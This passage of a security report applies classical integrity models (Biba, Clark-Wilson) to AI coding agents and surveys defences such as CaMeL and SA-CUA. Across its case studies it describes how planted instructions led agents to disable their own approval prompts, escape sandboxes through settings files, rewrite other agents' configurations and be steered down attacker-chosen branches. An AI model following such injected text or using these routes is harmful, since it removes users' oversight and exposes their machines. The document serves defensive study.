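UT Austin describes the Clark-Wilson policy as abstract, so anyone who uses it must supply the data and procedures. Clark and Wilson wrote their rules with business records in mind, and this report extends them to AI agents. In the date library, the agent has written in its notes that the project skips the slow tests. The maintainer wants useful lessons from the notes to be added to the instruction file, but only through a safe process.

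Suppose that the maintainer writes a small program called set-test-command, which can change just one line of the instruction file, the line that names the command for running the tests. A separate list contains three approved commands. All three run every test: the first runs them one after another, the second runs several at once, and the third prints more detail. The program works as follows:

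1. It reads a proposed command from the notes.
2. It compares the proposal with the approved list, character by character.
3. If the proposal matches an entry, the program replaces the line in the instruction file. Otherwise it leaves the file alone.
4. In both cases it adds an entry to the log.

The notes are the unconstrained data item, and set-test-command is the transformation procedure. The instruction file is constrained, as are the approved list and the log. The permission is the triple

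(maintainer, set-test-command, {instruction file, approved list, log}).

The notes file does not appear in the triple, which lists only constrained data.

The program rejects a command that skips the slow tests because no such command is on the list. It accepts the command to run several tests at once, which the agent might propose after learning that the tests finish sooner that way.

C4 requires the log entry to include the date, the user's account, the text of the note, the old and new lines, and the version of the approved list. The entry would not identify the stranger whose comment led to the note, because the agent wrote the lesson in its own words. It could do so only if the notes recorded their sources.

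A program can also fail to log properly. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's, described how an IBM business system called AAS dealt with this. Its transactions kept their own logs, but the security software and the database manager kept two more, so an investigator did not have to rely on the transactions' own logs. An agent's maintainer could similarly have the surrounding software keep a log that neither the model nor set-test-command can alter.

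Under E4, whoever certifies set-test-command may not run it. The maintainer runs it through the agent, so a colleague must certify it. The colleague also controls the list of people who may run it.

A maintainer who works alone cannot satisfy this rule by giving the agent its own account. Clark and Wilson stated separation of duty in terms of people, because people commit fraud, and acknowledged that a computer has trouble telling whether two accounts belong to one person. Murray had seen this problem at IBM. When an employee's job required two permissions that the software would not give to one user, managers gave the employee a second account. They meant no harm, but the second account confused the controls that the rule was supposed to provide.

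E1 is the rule a coding agent is most likely to break. The agent normally has a general file editor and a command line, and it could use either to change the instruction file without using set-test-command. The operating system would have to block every other way of writing to the file, including replacing the folder that contains it. The assurance group likewise warned that a weak operating system weakens even strong business software.

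The maintainer would also need a verification procedure. It could check that the instruction file names exactly one test command, that the command is on the approved list, and that every other line matches the last version a person approved. It could also run the tests on a fresh copy of the project to check the file against the outside world. Running the slow tests would show whether the stranger was right about them.

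### Fixed forms and free prose

The program set-test-command can meet C5 because the certifier can work out everything it might do. A note can contain anything, but the result is always one of the three approved commands or no change. The certifier checks those results and the short piece of code that makes the comparison.

An attacker could still influence which of the three commands the program selects. If the maintainer had approved a command that runs only the fast tests, the stranger's comment could lead to the change the stranger described, by a certified route. C5 restricts untrusted input to outcomes that the certifier has already accepted, so the approved list deserves as much care as the code.

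Suppose the program instead copies any sentence of up to 200 characters from the notes into the instruction file. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁰⁰ possible texts of the full length, or about 10²⁸⁶. That number alone does not rule out certification, since a payment program may also accept a huge range of amounts, and a certifier can cover them all by showing that the program rejects anything that isn't a positive number below some limit.

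The certifier has no such test for free prose. "Run all the tests before saving" and "Run all the tests before saving unless they are slow" are both grammatical sentences about tests. Their effect depends on how the model interprets them alongside everything else in the context window. A filter for forbidden words would catch only the wordings its author had thought of. A language model could judge each sentence, but then someone would have to certify the model's judgement for every possible note, including those written to mislead it. The program could also reject all prose, which would satisfy C5 but leave the maintainer with nothing to promote.

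Having a person approve each sentence is more practical. AAS had a similar step for business data. According to Murray's paper in Katzke and Ruthberg, AAS programs first checked the format of each input. When a user typed a customer number, the system displayed the customer's name and address for the user to confirm. Before saving anything, it showed a summary of the whole transaction, again for the user to confirm.

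Those questions worked because the users knew which customer they had in mind. The maintainer of the date library knows less, because the claim about the slow tests came from someone else. The maintainer can confirm that the new line matches the note without knowing whether the note is true. Approving each sentence also brings back what Clark and Wilson disliked in Biba, where a trusted person considers every item that moves from low to high integrity. This may be tolerable for an instruction file that changes a few times a month.

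### CW-Lite

In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (2006), Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer proposed CW-Lite, a weaker version of Clark and Wilson's model that software can check largely automatically. They read the original model as requiring formal verification of every trusted program, meaning a mathematical proof that the program behaves correctly, and thought this burden helped explain why most widely used systems had no such verification. Clark and Wilson's comments allow less demanding methods, provided they establish that the program works.

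Under CW-Lite, low-integrity data may enter a trusted program only through marked interfaces that filter it. An interface is a point where a program takes in data, such as one particular instruction to open a file. The filter either discards low-integrity data or upgrades it after a check.

To state this formally, let int(s) be the integrity level of subject s. The expression flow(sᵢ, s, I) means that subject sᵢ can write to something that s reads through interface I, and filter(s, I) means that s filters its input there. For every such flow, the three models require the following:

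| Model | Requirement for each flow from sᵢ to s | Requirement for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Biba's strict integrity | int(sᵢ) ≥ int(s) | None |
| Clark-Wilson | filter(s, I) | Someone has assured that it behaves correctly |
| CW-Lite | int(sᵢ) ≥ int(s) or filter(s, I) | The system can identify it as trusted code |

All three assume that the high-integrity data is sound at the start. Clark-Wilson requires filters everywhere because a programmer cannot know in advance which inputs will come from untrusted sources. CW-Lite identifies these inputs from the actual machine's security settings, so it needs filters at only a few interfaces.

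Shankar and colleagues built their version on SELinux, a set of mandatory access controls for Linux. Each program gets two sets of permissions. The default set lets it read only what trusted programs can write. The second also allows certain untrusted inputs, but applies only at interfaces the developer has marked as filtering. A separate tool checks the machine's security settings for unfiltered routes from untrusted programs to trusted ones.

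They tried this on OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and on vsftpd, a file-transfer server. In both, they found errors in the default security settings that let untrusted data reach trusted programs. The errors they wanted to detect included indirect ones, in which a user who cannot edit the login program's configuration file can still change it through a scheduled job.

The stranger's comment takes a similar route through the agent's notes. One session can read bug reports and write the notes, and a later session can read the notes and write the instruction file. A CW-Lite check of the date library could detect this route without interpreting the comment. The check reports a violation if nobody has marked the point where the later session loads the notes.

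But the maintainer could mark that point, attach a filter that does nothing, and pass the check. Shankar and colleagues say that CW-Lite ensures that nobody has left out the filtering code, but not that the code is correct. This may be acceptable for a login program, because its filter is conventional code that other people can inspect and test. A filter for an agent's notes would have to handle free prose. Nobody knows how to show that such a filter works, and CW-Lite would drop the requirement to show it.

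## Coding agents that changed their own settings

In the summer of 2025, GitHub Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts. Copilot is a coding agent that works inside editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). It normally asked the user before running a risky command, but it could edit files in the user's project without asking, and one of those files controlled whether the approval prompts appeared.

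### The Copilot flaw of 2025

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Rehberger noticed that Copilot saved its edits straight to disk, while many other editors showed the user a proposed change first. He then searched for settings in the project folder that an attacker could exploit, and found an experimental one, included in the ordinary version of the editor, that turned off every confirmation.

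The attack began with an instruction planted in text that the agent would read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report. The agent followed it and changed the settings file. The change took effect at once, so the agent could run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. Rehberger's basic demonstration only opened the calculator, but he also got Copilot to download malware and connect the machine to a remote server that could control it. The attack still worked when he wrote the instruction in invisible characters, though less reliably.

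Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it and later told him that it was already tracking the problem. Microsoft's advisory of 12 August, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, records no real attacks, and credits Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with finding it. The advisory lists a fixed version only for Visual Studio 2022, which is a separate product from VS Code, where Rehberger had demonstrated the attack. He wrote that Microsoft's August updates fixed the flaw.

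VS Code gained a broader protection on 11 September. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent now had to ask before editing system folders, files outside the project, and dotfiles (configuration files whose names begin with a dot). Microsoft had also noticed that users were not thinking enough about the consequences before turning on the setting that approves everything. It added a warning and renamed the setting, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again.

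Marzuk then found a way around the August fix. In a post of 27 November, which the vulnerability tracker Intruder reproduces, he wrote that Microsoft had released another fix under the number CVE-2025-64660. Microsoft had classed the first flaw as command injection, a failure to neutralise special text in a command. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes the second as improper access control, a term closer to those of the classical models.

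### The settings file under the two models

Rehberger and Microsoft do not mention the Biba or Clark-Wilson models, but both fit the case. Under Biba, the settings file belongs at a high integrity level because changing it could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The agent belongs at a lower level because it reads text written by strangers. All three of Biba's policies forbid writing to a higher level, so the system should have blocked the edit. The approval prompt would then have stayed on, and the user could have rejected the command that followed.

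The same file also held harmless preferences, such as the colour scheme, which Rehberger used to turn the editor red. Biba's labels apply to whole files, so protecting the approval setting would also stop the agent from changing the colour scheme. Clark and Wilson's model could separate the two, because someone could certify a procedure that changes only the colours.

The flaw also breaks Clark and Wilson's rule E4, which forbids anyone who runs a procedure from changing the list of who may run it. Copilot's tools correspond to the procedures and its approval settings to the list. The agent ran the tools and could also change the settings. The user of a personal computer does both too, which E4 would forbid in a firm's accounts department, but the approval prompt is meant to protect that user.

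Protecting this one file would not have been enough. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information, he found other project files that the agent could write to and that could be used to run code. One listed automated tasks for the editor, and another listed outside tool servers for the agent.

### Missing files and other programs' files

Two flaws from February 2026 show how a list of protected files can be incomplete. The first affected Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop commands from changing the rest of the machine. The CVE Program's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) classes it as a trust boundary violation, and the vulnerability database OSV gives the details under the same title. Claude Code made one of its settings files read-only inside the sandbox but did not protect another if that file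 did not exist when the session started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands to it, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox the next time it started. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw.

Claude Code's settings folder was writable from inside the sandbox, so protecting the existing files did not protect the settings as a whole. Biba's rule that a folder needs at least the integrity level of its contents covers this case.

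The second flaw affected Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. According to the CVE Program (2026), a prompt injection could lead the agent to change the settings of Git, a version control program. Those settings can include commands that Git runs automatically, outside Cursor's sandbox and without asking the user. Protecting only Cursor's own settings files would not have prevented this, because Git ran the commands. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5.

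### One agent rewriting another's settings

By September 2025, vendors had started to stop coding agents from overwriting their own settings. But many developers use several agents on the same project, for example to have one review another's code. Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published that month on Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot could still write to Claude Code's settings. After a prompt injection, Copilot adds a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the new configuration and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings.

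Copilot could also write to CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which let it change the other agent's instructions as well as its permissions. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider the problem severe enough for an immediate fix but told him it might improve its protections. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, agreed that well-designed agents had restricted changes to their own settings and that running several agents together removed this protection.

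In Biba's model, a single function, il, assigns an integrity level to every subject and object on the machine. Each vendor had in effect written its own il. The table shows this for two agents, A and B, which both run at the low level.

| File | Label under A's rules | Label under B's rules | Label the file needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's settings | High | Low | High |
| B's settings | Low | High | High |

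Agent A is allowed to write to agent B's settings file because A's rules treat it like any other file in the project, and B is allowed to write to A's for the same reason. Together they can change both files without either agent breaking its own vendor's rules. Each file's integrity label therefore has to be set for the whole machine, and it must be high enough for every program that relies on the file.

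The files that need protection can change when a program starts reading another vendor's files. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) describes a flaw, published in June 2026, in which Cursor ran commands from one of Claude Code's settings files without asking for specific approval. A malicious project could supply the file, or an agent could create it. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0. Until then, Cursor users needed to protect Claude Code's settings even if they didn't use Claude Code.

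Keeping machine-wide labels up to date is a lot of work, since every new program may add files that can run commands. Rehberger suggested that agents ask the user before writing to any dotfile or dot folder, a cruder rule that needs no list. This rule would cover most of the settings files in these cases, but not CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, whose names do not begin with a dot. VS Code began loading AGENTS.md by default in the same September release that introduced its dotfile protection. Rehberger also recommended isolating each agent's configuration from the other agents.

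Another option is to check a file when an agent loads it. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* says the company's coding agent, Vibe Code, uses a list of trusted folders to decide whether to load a project's configuration and agent files. This resembles strict integrity, which restricts reading as well as writing. However, a trusted folder may not stay trustworthy. VS Code has a similar check for whole projects, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once a user trusts a project, the tool servers in its configuration can start without another prompt. A file that an agent adds later could be covered by that earlier approval.

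### Files that current agents protect

Anthropic's current list of protected paths for Claude Code includes most of the agent's own .claude folder, VS Code's settings folder, Git's settings, the .mcp.json file that names outside tool servers, and the files that a command line runs when it starts. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before writing to these paths. In auto mode, now the usual default, a second model reviews the writes. Another mode skips the checks. The list exempts the agent's notes and does not name CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so the ordinary rules for edits apply to copies of those two files in the project's main folder. For VS Code, Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* gives a configuration that requires approval for edits to JSON files in the .vscode folder and to .env files, which often contain passwords, but approves all other edits automatically. The approval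 does not cover every write made through terminal commands, and users can turn it off by allowing everything. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, OpenAI's Codex running in VS Code can edit files in the project by default, but asks before using the internet or anything outside the project.

The maintainer of the date library would therefore have to protect the instruction file separately. Claude Code lets users write deny rules, which block an action in every mode. Anthropic explains that the program enforces these rules, so they protect the file much better than a line in it that forbids editing. A deny rule for the editing tool would still need support from the sandbox, since the agent may also be able to change the file from the command line.

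Asking for approval is also weaker than Biba's rule, which has no exception for a user who says yes. Approval is closer to endorsement, because a person decides whether to let a change into a trusted file. But Claude Code's prompt can offer to allow all edits to its settings folder for the rest of the session. If the user accepts this for a harmless change and the agent then reads a malicious bug report, the agent still has permission to edit the folder. Under the low-water mark policy, it would have lost that permission when it read the report.

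### Write protection as the ring policy

If the vendors write-protected every relevant file, an agent could read anything but could not change its own settings or instructions. This is Biba's ring policy, with the agent at a fixed level below those files. Write protection in effect starts the agent at a lower level, whereas each session in the earlier table for the date library started at the high level.

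The ring policy stops an agent from directly modifying protected files, but it does not restrict what the agent does at or below its own level after reading hostile text. In the date library, the agent could not delete the line about running all the tests, but it could still act on the stranger's mistaken comment, skip the slow tests in the current session, and save a faulty calendar conversion. If the comment were malicious, the agent might insert a deliberate bug or send the user's files to a site it had permission to contact.

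Under the ring policy, the model is largely responsible for validating what a coding agent reads. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was the most resistant to his test attacks, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people still needed to monitor the model's actions carefully, according to The Stack. Newer models may be harder to trick, but a better score on test attacks would not meet Biba's requirement that such checks be verified.

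VS Code has also restricted what its agent reads. In the older built-in agent, the user approves contacting a website and then separately approves adding the fetched text to the context window. Microsoft has deprecated that agent and plans to remove it in February 2027. With the replacement's web tool, the user still approves contacting the site but gets no separate prompt to review the text before the model uses it. In Biba's terms, this change moves VS Code closer to a pure ring policy.

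Docker's software runs programs in isolated environments called sandboxes. Agents in these sandboxes can change any file in the project, including build files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises users to treat the changed files like a proposed contribution from someone they do not trust, and to review them before trusting them on their own machines. This resembles the variant of Biba's model in which an object's label falls when a less trusted subject modifies it. The user's review then raises the label again. This approach covers files that a vendor's list might miss, but the user has to remember to review them. By default, the agent's changes appear on the user's disk immediately, so the user can easily run a changed file before anyone has checked it.

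### Starting the next session with clean orders

Write protection does limit how long an attack can last. If agents cannot change their settings or instruction files, each new session starts with the settings and instructions that a person last approved, and without the hostile text from the previous session in its context window. The attacker would have to mislead the agent again. Without write protection, one successful injection could affect every later session, including sessions that never read the hostile text. The Claude Code flaw was dangerous because the attacker's commands would run whenever the user restarted the program.

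This argument is a good reason for write protection, even though write protection does not make the current session safe. The argument depends on protecting everything that a new session loads or runs automatically. The original text may also remain in a source file or bug report, where the next session can find it. Rehberger warned that an attacker who had taken over a machine could plant the same instructions in the developer's other projects, from which they could spread to other people. Source code cannot simply be write-protected, because the agent's job is to edit it.

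An agent's notes affect its next session more directly. Claude Code exempts them from its protected paths, presumably because users would tire of approving every note. In the date library, the maintainer's order to run all the tests would remain in the instruction file, but the next session would also load the note saying that this project skips the slow ones.

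## CaMeL: splitting the agent so that the planner never reads untrusted text

Write protection leaves the current session exposed to whatever the agent reads. Biba's strict integrity would prevent this, but it would also stop the date library's agent from reading the bug report. One way around this is to split the agent, so that one language model reads the report and another decides what to do.

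### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) proposed a division of this kind in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text a stranger might have written, and has no tools. Willison assumed that the quarantined model might "go rogue at any moment".

A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that passes material between the two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

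1. The privileged model outputs a call to fetch the email. The controller runs it and stores the text in a variable named VAR1.
2. The privileged model outputs a request for a summary of VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model outputs an instruction to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

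The privileged model has handled the email without reading it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the instruction reaches only a model that cannot delete anything.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes the pattern as an instance of Biba's rule against reading less trusted data. In effect, Willison split one subject into two. The privileged model is a high-integrity subject that reads only the user's request and the names of variables. The quarantined model is a low-integrity subject that can read anything but can write only to low-integrity variables. It stores its answer in one of these variables, whose contents the privileged model never reads.

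Willison allowed one exception. The quarantined model may sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass the category on after checking that it belongs to the set. For a bug report, the categories might be "crash", "wrong date" and "new feature". As with the maintainer's list of approved test commands, the stranger can influence only which permitted result is chosen.

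Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". He expected assistants built this way to be harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would also undo the protection.

### The address in the meeting notes

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison had not noticed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the flaw and presents a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the flaw using the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

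A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps correctly, and the quarantined model extracts the address. But if someone has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The controller will then send the document there, even though the privileged model never read the planted text.

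The privileged model follows Biba's strict integrity policy, while the controller behaves like a program that runs under the ring policy but skips the validation. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") replaces this controller with one that performs the validation.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for the purpose runs the program one operation at a time, calling the quarantined model where the program asks for it.
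3. The interpreter attaches tags, which the paper calls capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values takes on their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags of the inputs with a security policy. Depending on the policy, it makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

If the tags are simplified to high and low integrity, the rule for a value that an operation f computes from v₁ to vₙ is

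L(f(v₁, …, vₙ)) = min{L(v₁), …, L(vₙ)},

where L(v) is the integrity level of v. Biba's audit calculated its corruption level in the same way, but it only recorded the result. CaMeL uses the result to stop a call.

The request about Bob's document would go through the interpreter as follows, with the levels filled in according to this rule.

| Operation in the plan | Result | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
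| Find the notes of the last meeting | The text of the notes | Low, because other people can write in them |
| Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | An email address | Low, because it came from the notes |
| Ask the quarantined model for the document's name | A file name | Low, for the same reason |
| Fetch the file with that name | The document | Low, because a low value selected it |
| Send the document to the address | An email, if the policy permits it | The interpreter checks the inputs first |

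In Willison's account, a typical policy permits an email only to a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the email goes out. Otherwise CaMeL can ask the user for approval. Either way, somebody has endorsed the address before the email is sent, by listing it in advance or by approving it when asked.

The tags can also stop the assistant from sending Bob a file he has no right to read. But if the planted text names a document Bob didn't ask for, the assistant will still send it if he is a trusted recipient and has permission to read it.

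The guarantee can be written with two functions. Let q be the user's request and d all the untrusted text. The planner P writes the program, and the interpreter R runs it to produce the actions a:

p = P(q), a = R(p, d).

Planted text cannot add an operation to the program, because d is not an input to P. But d is an input to R, where it supplies addresses, file names and amounts, and may determine which branch runs. The policies limit d's influence on R.

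Neither function tests whether d is true. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes harms that consist only of text, such as a misleading summary caused by a poisoned document. The date library's maintainer could receive a summary of the bug report that repeats the stranger's claim that everyone skips the slow tests.

### AgentDojo and the reported results

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents under attack. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much of the user's money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629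 security cases.

In each case, the benchmark plants the attack in something the agent is likely to read. Ordinary code then checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and Zhang's group did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also have fooled the judge.

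Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 (2025), solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for undefended o3. They report no successful injections within CaMeL's threat model, the set of attacks it is meant to stop. Tallam and Miller give 67% in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) without naming a model. That figure may come from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.

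Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. A token is a word or part of a word, and model providers charge by the token. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives identical figures for the median task, measured with the older GPT-4o, so the token figures and the success rate probably describe different models.

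*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes against CaMeL. In one, the user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker has replaced. CaMeL's developers consider this outside their threat model. In the other, CaMeL's answer quoted a hotel review word for word, including some words that the benchmark checks for.

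Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models, making three attempts at each task. In some runs they turned off the policy checks, leaving only the separation between the planner and the model that reads untrusted text.

| | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without attack, checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| Tasks solved without attack, checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
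| Successful attacks, checks off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, checks on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

The attack totals differ because many runs did not finish. These results cover only one of the four environments, so they do not contradict the 77%, but they suggest that the policies account for much of the loss in usefulness and that the separation provides most of the protection on this benchmark. One reason, Garby and colleagues found, is that in 97 of the 144 banking cases the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, if a user asks for a summary of recent payments, the resulting program has no operation for sending money.

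Two of the attacks that succeeded with the checks off came from a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool, which rebuilt an ordinary agent loop in Python. The equation p = P(q) still held, but the file's author could choose any tool.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are also older than CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues report that twelve earlier defences, which mostly tried to detect or resist malicious text, looked strong against fixed sets of attacks. Attackers who studied those defences then defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. CaMeL should hold up better because its planner never reads untrusted text, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack, but zero successful attacks on a fixed benchmark is poor evidence for that.

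### Leaks and gaps in the tags

A side channel leaks information without putting it in a message. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two in their own system. One relies on an indirect dependence between values, and the other on an error that the attacker triggers. The developers also discussed a third, based on timing, which their implementation reduces.

Tallam and Miller explain how such leaks work. If a program fetches a harmless web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. If a program stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition, an observer can learn one bit about the secret by checking whether the next step runs. These channels threaten confidentiality, which Biba's model does not cover.

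Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's interpreter and found further gaps, some of which affect integrity. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted, which breaks the rule that a result takes the lowest level of its inputs. CaMeL also updates a variable's tag only in the branch that runs. A variable that keeps its old value because a branch did not run can therefore reveal the secret that the condition depends on, even though the variable is still tagged public.

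The comparison with strict integrity is weakest when a program fails. CaMeL then prompts the privileged model for a new program and includes the error message, which may depend on untrusted text. CaMeL censors these messages, but nobody has proved that the censorship is sufficient. Strictly, therefore, p = P(q) holds only for the first attempt.

Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language to close gaps of this kind. They gave a computer-checkable proof that untrusted input cannot change trusted results in any program written in the language, unless the program explicitly endorses that input. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, tests each program on artificial data and corrects any errors before running it on the real account.

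With its checks on and GPT-5.2 as the model, Randori solved 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks. Randori lets the model mark certain file contents as trusted while writing the program, before any untrusted text has arrived. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, the score fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With the ability in place, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models, both times because the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced.

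### When the plan depends on the text

Paying a bill from a file is a mild case of a data-dependent task. The privileged model can write the steps in advance, and only the amount and the payee come from untrusted text. Following the instructions in a file is a severe case, because nobody can list the steps without reading the file.

Fixing a bug from a stranger's report is one of the tasks that this split restricts more severely. The privileged model could write a program that fetches the report, asks the quarantined model which of the library's functions it concerns, and runs the tests for that function. But to write the fix, the privileged model would need to know what is wrong, and it can't read the report to find out. The maintainer could read the report and describe the bug in a new request, which would endorse the description, but the maintainer would then be doing some of the work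 that the agent was supposed to save. In return, the stranger's remark could not lead to a change in the instruction file, since no plan for investigating a bug would include one.

Debenedetti and Zhang's group had encountered this limit in 2024 with a simpler defence, in which the model chose its tools before reading anything untrusted. Attacks succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. But the defence could not help when the result of one tool call determined what to do next, or when the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of cases. The group predicted that stronger isolation would still fail against text meant only to change a result, such as a hotel listing written so that the assistant always recommends that hotel.

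*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents seem to be the hardest case, since each click depends on what the screen shows. The planner writes the whole program before seeing the screen, with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

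Foerster and colleagues report that this kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That is 62 of 109 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With a single attempt, the agent solved 31. The 109 tasks were apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence.

Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, in which a misleading image or fake button deceives the quarantined model so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. The planner wrote that branch for a legitimate purpose, so the attacker adds no operation. In one test, an advertisement that resembled a cookie notice sent the agent to another website. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both defences.

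### Masking the untrusted parts of the screen

Seip and colleagues, who cite Biba's report directly, let the planner see the screen with the untrusted parts blacked out. Their system, SA-CUA, first masks the whole screen, then uses fixed rules to uncover the regions that only the operator of the site or program can change. On a forum, for example, the planner sees the menus but not the posts. If the rules fail to uncover a trusted region, the planner loses useful information but does not see an attack.

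A language model writes these rules for each type of page from the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's buttons, headings and other elements that exists mainly for screen readers. Before the model sees the tree, the system replaces the names and texts in it with their lengths, so text written by strangers cannot influence the proposed rules. A later check reads the text but can only remove rules. While the agent works, ordinary software applies the rules and blocks clicks and typing in untrusted regions.

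A quarantined model sees the full screen and can return values of predefined types, such as an address or a package name. The planner can pass these values on, but it has to get them endorsed before it can read them or use them in an important action. Suppose a user wants the Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one called termcolor. A component that has not seen the post uses trusted sources, such as the planner's existing knowledge, to work out which names to expect. Ordinary code then compares the recommended name with the expected ones and marks termcolor as trusted if it matches. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot get an unexpected package accepted.

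This resembles an approved list in the style of Clark and Wilson, except that the system draws up the list for each request. The list's quality depends on its sources. Seip and colleagues count GitHub as a reference authority for some values, although they acknowledge that its users could in principle manipulate what it shows.

The table gives their results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs, and the completion rates are averages.

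| | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks posing as a step in the task: success rate | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed during those attacks | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks substituting a false value: success rate | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Tasks completed during those attacks | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks completed, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
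| Ordinary web tasks completed, no attack | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA did much better than CaMeL here, though Seip and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves. SA-CUA performed best on the attack tasks, for which they had built the endorsement routes. It completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent, partly because many of them required acting on information that no trusted source could confirm. With another planner, GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times when the provider stored and reused the repeated parts of the prompt.

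On 160 hand-labelled screens, the masking rules exposed no free-form text from strangers, but they also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. An optional shortcut uncovers short items such as prices, dates and ratings even when a stranger supplied them, on the grounds that a price cannot contain an instruction. A false price can still lead the planner to the wrong purchase, so the shortcut relaxes strict integrity to make the agent more useful.

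Some leading models resist these attacks without any masking. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their harder cases to two Claude models with the provider's normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 completed all ten tasks, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which each time sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten cases are too few to show how often Opus 5 would fail, but a user who can tolerate an occasional mistake might reasonably prefer it to an agent that cannot finish half its work.

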